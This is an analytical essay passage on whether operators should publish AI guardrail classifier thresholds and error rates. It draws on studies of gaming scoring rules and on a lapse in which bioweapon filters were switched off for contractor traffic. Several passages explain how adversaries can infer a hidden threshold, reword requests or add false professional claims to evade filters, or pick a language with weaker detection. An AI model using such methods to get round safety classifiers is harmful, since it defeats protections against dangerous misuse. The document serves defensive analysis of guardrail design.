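Account limits slow anyone who needs many answers. Anthropic counts refused requests towards the number a developer may send in a given period, even when it doesn't charge for them. After the copying campaigns, it also tightened its checks on education, security research and startup accounts, the types most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. Genuine students, researchers and startups must now do more to prove who they are.

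An operator could go further and suspend accounts after a certain number of blocked messages, but that would also catch some honest users. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, a help page for users of Fable 5 and its successor, explains that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and web search results. Something the user never typed can therefore cause a block. The page also suggests editing a blocked message and trying again, and a user who does so could look much like someone probing the guardrail.

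Charging for blocked requests, as Anthropic does in three of its refusal categories, deters large-scale copying but hardly deters someone looking for a single threshold. If each blocked request cost one cent (an invented price), a ten-message search with five blocks would add five cents to the adversary's costs, while a campaign with a million blocked requests would add $10,000.

Honest users pay the same price per blocked request as attackers. A developer who has turned on fallback to a weaker model can pay for both the refused request and the weaker model's answer, although Anthropic gives a credit for part of the repeated processing. Inspect, a testing tool from the British government's AI Security Institute, doesn't include the charge for requests refused before any output in its cost estimates, so researchers who rely on those estimates may spend more than they planned.

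Legitimate biologists may still be blocked often, even though the false positive rates in those three categories are low. The help page says the biology safeguards deliberately cover a large fraction of requests that have both good and dangerous uses, and it advises against using Fable 5 for professional biology research for now. If Anthropic counts blocking a legitimate virology question as correct because its policy requires it, the measured false positive rate can be low even while many virologists pay for refused requests.

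Changing the threshold outdates what adversaries have learned, but those who can see scores need only another ten answers to find the new value. If they can't see scores, lowering the threshold from 0.70 to 0.65 blocks only the texts that scored between those two values, and any text well below 0.65 still passes. Honest users may find that a question that worked one day fails the next.

Determined adversaries can also adapt quickly. Anthropic reports that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Gaikwad leaves open whether a review rule that changes over time could defend against both gaming and learning adversaries, and reports no evidence either way.

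### Randomised thresholds

Researchers disagree about whether operators should randomise their decisions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) models defence as a game between a defender and an attacker. It finds that the defender must choose its rule at random, because an attacker facing a fixed rule could aim for the most profitable attack that the rule allows. The defender needs to mix only simple rules, each of which sets a threshold on how much the attacker would gain. A follow-up, *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (2021), likewise finds that the best defence in its model amounts to choosing at random among threshold classifiers.

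In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) argue that defences should avoid randomness where possible if adversaries can see how the defences work. They found that randomness can make a deployed defence less secure, that removing it makes the defence easier to test, and that a truly robust defence loses nothing by being predictable.

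Much of this disagreement turns on what a failed attempt costs. In the earlier example of a random threshold, a harmful message scoring 0.69 had a 10% chance of passing, and its sender could keep trying for free. Suppose instead that passing is worth 10 units to the sender and each failure costs c units, perhaps through a fee or the loss of an account. Another attempt is worthwhile only if

0.1 × 10 > 0.9 × c

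so the sender gives up once a failure costs more than about 1.1 units. Randomness then works, but only in combination with a penalty. The sender of a harmless message that also scores 0.69 faces the same 90% chance of paying it.

An operator could prevent repeated attempts from working by drawing one threshold at random for each account and keeping it fixed. Resending a message from the same account would then achieve nothing. But two customers would be treated differently for as long as they kept their accounts, and neither could discover why. A group with 20,000 accounts could still test them to find the ones with lenient thresholds.

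### Security by obscurity

Computer security specialists have long objected to protecting a system by hiding how it works, a practice they call security by obscurity. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) traces the objection to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captured it. The mathematician Claude Shannon later advised designers to assume the enemy knows the system.

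Hall and colleagues accept that secrecy can help, because an attacker first has to find out how the system works. But they think relying on it as the main protection is risky and creates false confidence. They also think secrecy tends to make systems weaker over time, since outsiders can't find and report the faults. The US standards agency NIST invites this scrutiny by choosing encryption methods through open competitions, in which entrants publish full descriptions of their methods for other experts to attack.

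An operator that believes its secret threshold is keeping adversaries out could put off improving a weak classifier. Organizations showed similar false confidence in anonymized data. They removed names from records such as film-viewing histories and published them, believing that nobody could identify the people concerned. They took the risk more seriously only after researchers showed that it could be done.

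Kerckhoffs' principle allows one secret, the key, but a threshold is a poor substitute for a key. A modern encryption key might be any of 2^128 values, and a wrong guess normally reveals only that the guess was wrong. A threshold with three decimal places has about a thousand possible values, and each answer from the guardrail can rule out half of those that remain. Replacing a key also doesn't affect which messages people can send, whereas changing a threshold affects whose messages get through.

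The comparison with cryptography also has limits that favour withholding. A good cipher works just as well after publication because knowing the method doesn't help anyone who lacks the key, but a classifier can become less accurate once people know its clues, as with the drug dealers' code word. Hall and colleagues connect this with Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. They count guardrails among the parts of AI systems that rely on such measures, and they know of no good parallel in security research for a disclosure that by itself makes a system less useful.

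Even so, they think disclosing these measures has important benefits, because outsiders who can't see them get a very incomplete picture of the system. They leave this conflict unresolved. They also stress that the security tradition doesn't require disclosing every detail, so that tradition can't settle whether a particular number should be public.

Guardrails also differ from other software in how well their flaws can be repaired. A security researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the developer before the public, to allow time for a fix. This works best when the fix removes the flaw. An operator can retrain a classifier to catch one kind of disguised request, but the classifier will probably still miss others. Hall and colleagues cite the AI researcher Sam Marks's suggestion that biosecurity may be a better comparison for AI, because vulnerabilities are hard to fix there too. They note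 that this comparison would give governments more of the responsibility.

The warning against relying on secrecy still applies to thresholds, and an operator can test whether it is relying on secrecy. It could hire two groups of testers with the same access to the service, tell only one group the threshold, and compare how much prohibited material each group gets through. If the results are similar, the operator has little reason to fear publishing the threshold. If the informed group does much better, withholding the threshold gives some protection, but anyone who can work it out from the service's answers will get the same advantage.

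## Whether people adapt to a published threshold

Knowing a threshold helps testers only if it changes what they write. Whether it does depends on what else they know about the classifier and how easily they can change their text. Researchers have measured how people adapted to scoring rules in a welfare programme and a phone experiment, and have modelled how bots could adapt to a detector.

### The four conditions applied to text

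Cofone and Strandburg argue that the danger of gaming depends on how imperfect the classifier is, what people can change, how hard the change is, and whether it makes them more deserving. Text sent to a guardrail meets these four conditions for gaming more often than a loan or job application does.

A guardrail's classifier is nearly always imperfect because it has only the text to go on, while the harm often depends on what the sender will do with the answer. For example, a nurse and a poisoner can ask about a fatal dose in exactly the same words.

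Cofone and Strandburg point out that people can't game choices that belong entirely to the designer, such as the training data. The threshold is also such a choice, although senders can change every word of their messages. Publishing the threshold tells senders how low their score has to be, but not which words to change. When a system combines many variables, people often can't tell which changes would help, but they can pool what they learn. Cofone and Strandburg cite research on Uber drivers who used online communities to find ways around the company's software, while Uber kept closing the loopholes.

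Rewording a message usually takes minutes, far less than the years needed to build a good credit record. It still has drawbacks for the sender if it makes the message less useful or if failed attempts could lead the operator to close the account. Senders who know the threshold and can see their scores can reduce these drawbacks because they can tell when they have changed the message enough.

It is especially hard to check in text whether a change makes the sender more deserving. If the nurse adds that she works on a poisons ward and her question then passes, she has corrected the classifier's mistake with accurate information, but a poisoner who adds the same sentence has gamed it. The operator sees identical messages, so if more people get through by rewording after it publishes a threshold, it can't tell how much of the increase is harmful.

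### Colombia's poverty score

Between 1994 and 2003, Colombian municipalities interviewed millions of people for a Census of the Poor. A formula turned each family's answers about housing, utilities, education and income into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families who scored 47 or less could get subsidized health insurance. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2010) examined about 18 million urban records for signs that someone had altered the answers.

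They looked for bunching, an unusual concentration of cases on the favourable side of a line. Families who score 46 or 48 live in much the same conditions, so without manipulation similar numbers should get each score. Up to 1997 the records showed no consistent break at 47. From 1998 the number of people dropped sharply just above the line, and the drop grew over the following years. The government had given municipal officials the formula some time after July 1997.

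The eligibility line existed before the break appeared, and Camacho and Conover describe it as known. Bunching began only when officials could also see how each answer affected the score. This resembles the difference between publishing a guardrail's threshold and publishing its classifier. It suggests that people adapt little to a published threshold unless they can also work out scores.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of releasing the formula, because growing public awareness of the cutoff may also have contributed to the bunching. In the early years, many residents thought that an interview was enough to qualify them, so politicians could win support by arranging more interviews before elections. Politicians had less reason to alter scores until the public understood that a low score was necessary.

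Camacho and Conover attribute the large-scale manipulation mainly to local officials, though they don't rule out that individual families lied. They found about 415,000 people whose records were suspiciously similar to others from the same municipality and month. Of these, 97% scored below 47, compared with about half of the respondents in a national household survey from 1993. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day and gave all of them a score of 31.

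A false answer that lowered the score to 31 was as easy to enter as one that lowered it to 46, so whoever produced those 45,000 records didn't need to aim just below 47. Someone who loses nothing by rewording a message can likewise aim far below any plausible threshold. Knowing the exact threshold matters more to people who lose something with each further change.

Several other explanations for the break fit the evidence poorly. When Camacho and Conover applied the formula to separate household surveys from 1997 and 2003, they found no break at 47, so a recession in 1999 is unlikely to have caused the break. Municipalities had not switched to interviewing in poorer neighbourhoods either. The break was larger where the previous mayoral election had been close, but only in interviews from the six months before a vote.

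By their rough estimate, about three million people had their scores falsified, equal to about a third of the number who should have qualified. This cost about 7% of the health and social security budget. Some of these people may have needed the help anyway, in which case the false scores partly made up for a poor formula.

Colombia responded in 2003 with a new questionnaire and a secret formula. Camacho and Conover cite later research that found that individuals manipulated the second census too. Secrecy therefore didn't end the manipulation, although it may have reduced it.

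They also compare their results with studies of bunching in the United States and Britain, where people knew the thresholds for benefits or taxes. Taxpayers know their own income, so they can see exactly how far they are from a published threshold and may be able to earn or report a little less. A chatbot user who sees only that a message failed can't tell how far it was from the threshold.

### An experiment in Kenya

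In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) tested what happens when people see a scoring rule. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and gave them an app that recorded how they used their phones. The app imitated the lending apps common in Kenya, which use such records to estimate whether someone will repay a loan.

In some weeks, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if it guessed from their phone use that they had a high income. Other offers rewarded people whose phone use suggested they were intelligent, or who used their phones a lot. The researchers chose at random which participants would see the rule behind the guess. Those participants could see how much each phone habit counted and use a calculator to find out how much they would earn by changing their habits.

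The standard rule for income rewarded outgoing calls and penalized outgoing texts. Compared with ordinary weeks, participants who couldn't see the rule made an average of 6.6 fewer calls a week and sent 14.4 more texts, both in the wrong direction. Those who could see it made 11.8 more calls and sent 15.7 fewer texts. However, all four differences are small enough to be due to chance.

The effect on accuracy is clearer. The researchers measured the typical gap between what the app paid people and what it should have paid them given their real characteristics. Across the three kinds of offer, the gap was $4.00 when the standard rule was hidden and $4.93 when it was visible, an increase of 23%.

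They also tested a "strategy-robust" rule that allowed for people's attempts to change their scores. To design it, they first paid participants to change one habit at a time and measured how much they changed it. Their model assumes that each further change is harder than the last. If a rule pays b cents for each extra action, and x extra actions cost the participant ½ × c × x² cents in effort and inconvenience, the participant's net gain is

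b × x − ½ × c × x²

The gain is largest at x = b / c, so people change a habit more when the reward is high or the cost coefficient, c, is low. A negative number in the table is a deduction for each action, which rewards people for doing less.

| Phone habit | Standard rule (cents per action) | Robust rule (cents per action) | Cost coefficient, c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing calls | 0.625 | 0.542 | 0.591 |
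| Outgoing texts | −0.395 | −0.107 | 0.035 |
| Incoming texts | 0.065 | 0 | 0.038 |
| Evening texts | 0 | −0.121 | 0.058 |

By this formula, the standard rule would lead a participant to make about one more call a week but send 11 fewer texts, because people can so easily change how many texts they send. The robust rule reduces the deduction for an outgoing text, so that deduction would lead the participant to send only about three fewer. The robust rule changes the reward for calls much less.

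When participants could see the robust rule, the typical error was $4.31, about 8% more than with the hidden standard rule. A later version of the paper, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025), estimates the loss from disclosure at 9.3% with the robust rule and still at 23% with the standard one. The true loss with the robust rule could plausibly be from about 1% to 18%.

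A guardrail built on the same principle would give less weight to vocabulary, which senders can easily replace, and more to features they can't change without losing what they want. This is harder with language than with phone habits. The Kenyan rules added up at most three habits, but a sender can reword a request in countless ways, and a guardrail based on a language model has no short list of weights to adjust.

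The experiment also tested publishing a classifier rather than a threshold. The app's payments rose and fell gradually with the score, so there was no threshold. Participants who saw the rule learned which changes would raise their score and by how much, which a published threshold would not tell them.

Some people were much better at adapting than others. The researchers estimated that participants at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found adapting 2.5 times easier than those at the 10th. If guardrail users differ in the same way, publishing more about a classifier could help a skilled adversary more than an ordinary user who wants to correct a mistake.

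Operators could instead retrain the classifier each time people adapt to it. Björkegren and colleagues simulated this in an example they chose to show how standard methods can fail. Once people had adapted, a standard rule had an average squared error of 3,961. Retraining reduced this to 626 the first time and to 8.4 the second. After 100 rounds it was 2.1, slightly worse than the 1.9 that a robust rule achieved from the start. When the researchers retrained only on the latest round of data, the rule swung back and forth without settling. An operator that keeps publishing its updates might therefore go through periods of very large errors before it reached a stable rule.

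### How much room a bot detector leaves

In *Responsiveness Verification*, Cheon, Stewart and colleagues (2025) tested how easily bots could get past a social network's bot detector. They trained 901 simple detectors on features of Twitter accounts, then specified how a bot could change those features. For instance, a bot could post more often but couldn't change its number of followers. Their method samples possible changes at random and checks how often they alter the detector's answer. They counted an answer as gameable unless a statistical test indicated that fewer than 5% of the possible changes would alter it.

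They measured accuracy using AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen bot a higher bot score than a randomly chosen human account. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table shows the best detector they found for each of four approaches.

| How they chose the detector | Gameable answers according to the check | Gameable answers in fact | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
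| Ignore gaming | 63.0% | 60.0% | 0.763 |
| Use only features bots can't change | 0% | 0% | 0.570 |
| Limit gaming with an approximate check | 0% | 57.1% | 0.754 |
| Limit gaming with an exact check | 9.9% | 9.9% | 0.727 |

A detector that used only features people can't change couldn't be gamed, but it was little better than guessing. A text guardrail can't use this approach because senders control all of the text. With the exact check, the researchers reduced gameable answers from 60.0% to 9.9% and lost only 0.036 of AUC. But only 76 of the 901 detectors passed that check, so an operator that didn't look for those 76 would probably have chosen a more vulnerable one.

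The approximate check used a simplified description of what bots could change. Its result was that the chosen detector had no gameable answers, when the true share was 57.1%. An operator relying on a similar check could publish its settings in the mistaken belief that nobody could exploit them. The operator could also withhold a threshold and think its classifier was sound, when a bot making random changes would often get through.

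If 5% of possible changes work, a bot that tries 60 of them independently has a 95% chance of at least one success, even without knowing the threshold. Hiding the threshold may therefore do little to protect a classifier that is very easy to game, and repairing the classifier may do more good. Publishing the threshold matters more when few changes work and the adversary can tell which ones come close.

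Cheon and colleagues didn't use real bots in the test or disclose a threshold to anyone. Their figures show how many opportunities a detector leaves for gaming it under their assumptions about bots, not how many people would take them. They also tested four small language models, which are not guardrails. They found that simple changes to the form of harmful requests more than doubled the share that one model answered but hardly changed the share that another answered.

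### When secrecy reduces accuracy

Some theoretical work, such as the paper by Ghalme and colleagues that Cofone and Strandburg cite, suggests that hiding a rule can make decisions based on it worse.

In the earlier rewording example, the operator published a stricter threshold of 0.60 because it expected people to reword messages scoring up to 0.70. Suppose the operator keeps that threshold but stops publishing it, and senders guess that it is 0.70. People with harmless messages scoring 0.65 then see no need to reword them, and the guardrail blocks all of those messages.

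This argument for publication assumes that the operator set its threshold expecting people to reword, and that people know enough to respond as it expects. An operator that set its threshold for people who don't reword wouldn't get this benefit from publishing it. Chatbot users who can't see their scores wouldn't know from a published threshold whether to reword. If the operator also disclosed individual scores, harmless users could tell whether to reword, but so could adversaries.

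Cofone and Strandburg also cite *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (2022), in which Qiaochu Wang and colleagues found that publishing an algorithm may improve its predictions even when gaming takes little effort. This is surprising because gaming usually makes a system less informative.

Björkegren and colleagues show that manipulation can help when the people a rule is meant to favour also find it easiest to adapt, because adapting is then evidence in their favour. Similarly, employers can learn something from a difficult qualification even if the course taught nothing useful, because able people find it easier to get.

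For a guardrail, this requires harmless users to find rewording easier than harmful ones do. The assumption is plausible for abusive comments, since a critic can remove an insult and keep the criticism, while someone who wants to hurt a person would defeat their purpose by removing it. It is much less plausible for dangerous information, because unless the operator checks users' jobs, a poisoner can claim to work on a poisons ward as easily as a nurse who does. The theoretical argument for publication is therefore strongest for hateful or abusive speech and weakest for weapons, where gaming could also do the most harm.

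A partial disclosure can also change behaviour, depending on which part people learn. Björkegren and colleagues cite a study from Indonesia in which a census added a question about flat-screen televisions. People then under-reported owning one by 16% in a follow-up survey, to appear less wealthy. They could guess from the question which answer might count against them, without needing to know a formula or a threshold.

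A guardrail's list of forbidden categories gives people a similar hint about which changes lower the score, while the threshold tells them only how far the score must fall. If changes are easy to make, the hint is useful even without the threshold, because people can change more than necessary. The threshold is useless to someone who can't tell which changes lower the score. On this evidence, detailed examples or clues could help adversaries more than the threshold would, even though the middle course publishes at least the categories and withholds the threshold.

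### How far the evidence carries over to guardrails

None of these studies compares the same AI guardrail with its threshold published and with it withheld. The Colombian and Kenyan studies show that real people adapt when they have a reason to and can see how a score works. They are most relevant to open classifiers and services that return scores, where a sender can work out how each change affects the result, and less relevant to a chatbot that shows only whether a message passed.

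A guardrail is also easier to learn about by trial and error than a poverty score. Colombian municipalities generally interviewed each household only once, so a family couldn't try several sets of answers to see which one qualified. A chatbot user can try several wordings in an hour and learn from the responses. Withholding information may therefore protect a poverty score better than it protects a guardrail, and publishing a guardrail's threshold may add less to what adversaries can find out themselves.

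The rewards differ too. Participants in Kenya could earn up to 1,000 shillings in a week, and families in Colombia could get health insurance. A bored teenager might value a forbidden answer less than that, while an organized fraud group might value a working scam message far more. We can learn little about a weapons filter from an average accuracy loss of 9% or 23%, because a few determined people could do most of the damage. The spam evidence is limited in a different way. Hardt and colleagues only estimated how spammers would respond to their filter and didn't observe their responses.

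An operator can get better evidence about its own service before it publishes anything. Björkegren and colleagues used their estimates of how easily people change their habits to predict the loss from publishing a robust rule instead of hiding a standard one. They predicted a loss of at most 4% across the three kinds of offer, and later estimated it at up to 8% from the experiment. The prediction was too low, but they could make it without revealing the rule. An operator could similarly pay testers to reword harmful and harmless messages, then measure how much each change lowers the score and how well the reworded message still serves its original purpose.

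If the operator then publishes the threshold, it can look for bunching in its records, as Camacho and Conover did. In an invented example, 3.0% of messages scored just below the threshold before publication and 2.9% just above it. A month later the shares are 3.6% and 2.3%. If nothing else changed, senders have probably moved about 0.6% of all messages across the line. A news event or a new group of users could also change the scores, so the operator would need a comparison, such as a similar service with the same classifier and an unpublished threshold. Reviewers would have to read some of the messages to separate gaming from honest corrections. The method would also miss people who reword far more than they need to, like the officials who gave 45,000 Colombians a score of 31.

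## What a threshold tells the public, and what error rates tell it

Even if nobody gamed a published threshold, publishing it would be worthwhile only if the public learned something from it. A score of 0.8 means that the platform is 80% sure about a post only with some classifiers, and a new version of the classifier can make that false. But a reader who hears that a platform acts on posts scoring 0.8 or more will probably assume that it is at least 80% sure about each of them.

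### What a score of 0.8 means

A classifier is calibrated if its scores are accurate probabilities, but one that is calibrated on one set of posts may not be calibrated on another. Suppose a developer calibrates a classifier on a collection in which half the posts are harmful. Among posts scoring 0.8 in that collection, there are four harmful posts for each harmless one. On a platform where only one post in 1,000 is harmful, the odds that a post scoring 0.8 is harmful fall from 4:1 to 4:999, or about a 0.4% chance. The developer can correct the scores if it knows how common harmful posts are, but the public can't tell from the published threshold whether it did.

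Guardrails that use a language model can have a different problem, which is that moving the threshold barely changes their decisions. In *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, O'Herlihy and Català (2026) used a language model to audit moderation decisions on Reddit, where both work. A model assigned its final verdict a probability between 0.95 and 0.99 even when the verdict reversed. They explain that by the time a model writes its verdict, it has already committed to a line of reasoning. If a guardrail behaved like this, nearly all its scores would be below 0.05 or above 0.95. Its operator could lower the threshold from 0.9 to 0.1, which would look like a severe crackdown, and change hardly any decisions.

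O'Herlihy and Català got a more useful signal by adding a probability from an earlier step, in which the model assessed whether the opposite decision could also be justified. After they fitted this signal to about 20,000 audited decisions, its estimates for other decisions differed from the actual rates by about 4 to 6 percentage points on average. So operators can improve poorly calibrated scores, but they need labelled examples.

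A new version of a classifier can also make a threshold misleading. Suppose version 1 scores harmless virology questions at about 0.85 and dangerous ones at about 0.95, while version 2 scores them at about 0.50 and 0.70. With a threshold of 0.8, version 1 blocks both kinds and version 2 blocks neither. The operator therefore lowers the threshold to 0.6, so that version 2 blocks only the dangerous questions. Anyone following the published threshold would conclude that the guardrail had become stricter, when it had stopped blocking harmless questions.

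Users can notice that a guardrail's behavior has changed without knowing why. The Understanding AI writer who triggered Fable 5's guardrail by asking "What is protein?" soon got a normal answer to the same question. Anthropic could have changed the classifier, the threshold or something else, and the writer could not tell which.

### One threshold in two languages

A hypothetical platform flags posts in two languages at a threshold of 0.8. The classifier wrongly flags 2% of harmless posts in the first language and 8% in the second. Each day, users write 900,000 harmless posts in the first language and 100,000 in the second, so the platform wrongly flags 18,000 posts in the first and 8,000 in the second. The second language accounts for a tenth of the harmless posts but almost a third of the wrongful flags. Readers can't see this disparity from the rate for the whole platform, which is 2.6%.

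The difference could have at least two causes. The classifier might give higher scores to everything in the second language, harmful or not, or it might be worse at telling harmful posts from harmless ones in that language. The table shows what each would look like.

| Language and threshold | Harmless posts wrongly flagged | Harmful posts missed |
|---|---|---|
| First language, 0.8 | 2% | 20% |
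| Second language, 0.8, if all scores run high | 8% | 5% |
| Second language, 0.9, if all scores run high | 2% | 20% |
| Second language, 0.8, if the classifier is worse | 8% | 20% |
| Second language, 0.9, if the classifier is worse | 2% | 50% |

If all scores in the second language run high, the platform can give both groups the same error rates by using a threshold of 0.9 for that language. If the classifier is worse in that language, a higher threshold only replaces wrongful flags with missed threats and frauds, so the platform has to improve the classifier.

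Both error rates for each language would show how the platform treats the two groups and which explanation fits. Readers could not learn any of this from a single threshold of 0.8 or from a pair of thresholds of 0.8 and 0.9.

### Starting with the error profile

Cofone and Strandburg would therefore have operators publish error profiles first. They argue that almost everyone in the debate cares about the quality of decisions, including those who favour secrecy, who object to gaming because it makes decisions worse. An error profile measures that quality directly, and it can show differences between groups that an overall error rate hides. In their example, a system with an overall error rate of 10% is right 97% of the time for one group and 65% of the time for another. These figures are consistent if the second group makes up about 22% of the cases.

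They also hold that publishing an error profile creates no gaming risk because, in their view, people can game a system only if they learn about something they can change. An applicant who learns that a lender wrongly rejects 8% of good borrowers still doesn't know what to change on the form.

Operators need a classifier because they rarely know the right answer in every case. Cofone and Strandburg suggest estimating error rates by reviewing a sample of cases more carefully, by checking how earlier decisions turned out, or at least by using the test data that machine learning developers usually have. They would make disclosure of error rates compulsory for any decision system in which society has a significant interest.

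If both error rates are low for every group, Cofone and Strandburg see no major reason to demand more for the sake of accountability. If both are high, the operator should have to justify using the system at all, perhaps as an inexpensive first check before a careful review. Between these cases, they look for systems in which one kind of error is much more common than the other or one group suffers more errors.

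A lopsided profile can be right. Refusing food stamps to a family that needs them probably does more harm than giving them to one that doesn't, so a benefits system should lean towards approval. But a profile may also be lopsided because the operator favoured the error that harms it less. Cofone and Strandburg would therefore presume that a lopsided profile calls for further disclosure unless the operator can justify the imbalance.

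Two groups can have the same total error rate but different kinds of errors. Critics of COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, pointed out that it was wrong about equally often for black and white defendants. But its mistakes about black defendants were more often false predictions that they would reoffend, while its mistakes about white defendants were more often false predictions that they would not.

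On the two-language platform, the error rates of 2% and 8% would trigger the presumption. The platform might explain that it had few training posts in the second language. A regulator could then ask what collecting more would cost, and require details of the training data if the answer was unconvincing. Cofone and Strandburg think operators can ordinarily disclose the characteristics of their training data and key design parameters without helping people game the system. A threshold is arguably a key design parameter, so the public might eventually see it, but only after the error rates had given a reason to ask for it.

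This test can give opposite results for a guardrail because harmful content is so rare. In the earlier chatbot example, the guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 missed 5% of harmful conversations and wrongly blocked 1% of harmless ones, so it seems to lean towards letting things through. But those rates amount to 50 missed conversations and 9,990 wrongly blocked ones, which make it seem to lean heavily towards blocking. A disclosure rule would have to require both the rates and the numbers, or operators could choose whichever made them look more balanced.

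### Whether error rates help adversaries

Publishing error rates can create a gaming risk when people have a copy of the classifier, because they can use the rates to work out the threshold. Suppose the platform reports that its guardrail wrongly flagged 2.3% of a public test set of 1,000 harmless posts. Anyone with the classifier can score and rank the same posts. The guardrail must have flagged the 23 highest-scoring posts, so the threshold lies between the 23rd and 24th highest scores. If those scores are 0.812 and 0.806, an adversary can locate the threshold to within 0.006.

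Even if the platform kept the test set private, an adversary could collect 10,000 similar harmless posts. If the reported rate was 2%, about 200 of them should score above the threshold, give or take 27 by chance. The threshold would then probably lie between the 173rd and 227th highest scores. Rounding the published rate makes the estimate even less precise.

This leak matters little where people can see the guardrail's decisions, because they could find the threshold with about ten messages anyway. Cofone and Strandburg's claim is too strong for a platform that hides its decisions, for example by quietly showing posts to fewer people.

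Detailed error rates can also help people evade a classifier they don't have. If a platform announced that it missed 20% of scams in one language and 50% in another, scammers who could write in both would know which to use. An operator could avoid this by publishing each group's rate of wrongful flags but giving miss rates for the most serious harms only to a regulator. But the public, seeing only the wrongful-flag rates of 2% and 8%, couldn't tell whether the classifier's scores ran high in the second language or it was worse at distinguishing harmful content from harmless content.

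### Error rates that operators choose for themselves

Supporters of publishing thresholds can reply that an error rate is an estimate made by a method the operator chooses, while a threshold is a number in the software's settings.

The choice of measure can also change the result. The EU's Digital Services Act calls for services to report indicators of accuracy, and the simplest is the share of all decisions that were right. In the chatbot example, that share is 99.0% at a threshold of 0.5 and 99.88% at 0.9. It would be 99.90% with the guardrail switched off, because 999,000 of the million conversations were harmless. A company could also report how often users' appeals succeed, but that measure leaves out users who didn't appeal and harmful content the classifier missed.

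The test set matters as much as the measure. Anthropic reported that a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons detected 94.8% of harmful queries in a preliminary test, with no false positives. It concluded that the classifier would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* explains that the test used just over 300 prompts, which were artificial to protect users' privacy.

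Anthropic also gave an overall accuracy of 96.2%. If every prompt was either harmful or harmless, these figures imply that about 73% were harmful, leaving roughly 80 harmless ones. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.6% of harmless prompts would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of those 80. So even if real students write like the artificial prompts, the classifier could wrongly flag as many as one in 28 of their questions.

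Anthropic has since published figures for self-assessment, a system in which Claude judges each conversation right after answering. According to BusinessToday's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, Claude records the reason for a flag, the kind of harm, the priority and whether it refused, none of which the user sees. The system has run on much of Claude's traffic since June 2026. It sends conversations for investigation but doesn't block anything.

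On Fable 5, self-assessment found 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Anthropic reported a false positive rate of 1%. A developer can publish figures like these even for a system that writes its judgement in words and so may have no numerical threshold.

The 78% measures agreement with another classifier, though, not the share of all harmful conversations detected. Suppose there were 1,000 harmful conversations and the stronger classifier flagged 900 of them and nothing else. Self-assessment would have found 702 of those 900. Its true detection rate could be from 70.2%, if it found none of the other 100, to 80.2%, if it found all 100. The lower end is more likely if the same disguises fool both systems.

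The 1% false positive rate also needs a definition. It normally means that 1% of harmless conversations are flagged. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, then out of a million conversations, the system would flag 780 of the 1,000 harmful ones and 9,990 harmless ones. Some people use the term for the share of flags that are wrong, which would mean only about eight mistaken flags. Self-assessment doesn't block requests, so its mistakes don't deny users an answer, but they do reduce users' privacy because Anthropic may keep flagged conversations for investigation.

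An error rate should cover the whole guardrail. Anthropic has described a two-stage design like the one tested with PGuard. For such a design, publishing only the first stage's error rate would overstate how often users are denied an answer.

Operators also decide what counts as an error. The usual method is to compare a classifier's decisions with those of human moderators. O'Herlihy and Català instead had a model check whether the written rules could justify each of more than 193,000 decisions, none of which affected live posts. In a sample of ordinary Reddit traffic, the audit found that the moderation model could defensibly have approved about 80% of the harmful posts it had supposedly missed. If the audit was right, only about 20% of those reported misses were real mistakes.

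The same model scored 45.7% on F1, which combines precision and recall, when its decisions were compared with the moderators'. An audit found 92.3% of its decisions defensible. An operator could truthfully publish either number. They differ partly because F1 gives no credit for correctly approving harmless posts, while the audit does. The auditor was also a language model, which might have justified decisions too readily.

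Clearer rules can reduce this uncertainty. When O'Herlihy and Català gave the auditor increasingly detailed versions of one community's rules, the share of decisions that could have gone either way fell by 10.8 percentage points. An operator that publishes error rates should therefore also publish the instructions its reviewers used. Otherwise it could cut its reported false positives by counting borderline posts as violations.

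### Traffic that bypassed the classifier

Error rates and thresholds both describe a guardrail that is running. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) disclosed that the company's biological weapons classifiers had not been running on part of its traffic for eleven months. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the classifiers blocked nothing from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors converse with Anthropic's models and rate the answers. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and produced around 133 million exchanges.

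A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged, so Anthropic would not have noticed the problem from its ordinary logs. Outside companies had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic acknowledged that someone with harmful intentions could probably have been hired.

Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything the contractors had written. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. Of the other 440, 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately tested the safeguards. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*, a French news article, reports that people then read the remaining 62 and a sample of 30 from the exercises. They found no clearly malicious use, only a handful of conversations that might have had both good and dangerous purposes.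 How reassuring this is depends on Sonnet 5's miss rate, the share of dangerous biology transcripts it fails to mark.

A published threshold of 0.8 would have been accurate throughout those eleven months but would not have revealed the problem. Test results would not have revealed it either, because the classifier itself worked. The public would have needed to know the guardrail's coverage, which is the share of traffic it screens. If a guardrail catches 95% of the harmful content it screens, but 10% of harmful content never reaches it, it catches only 85.5% overall.

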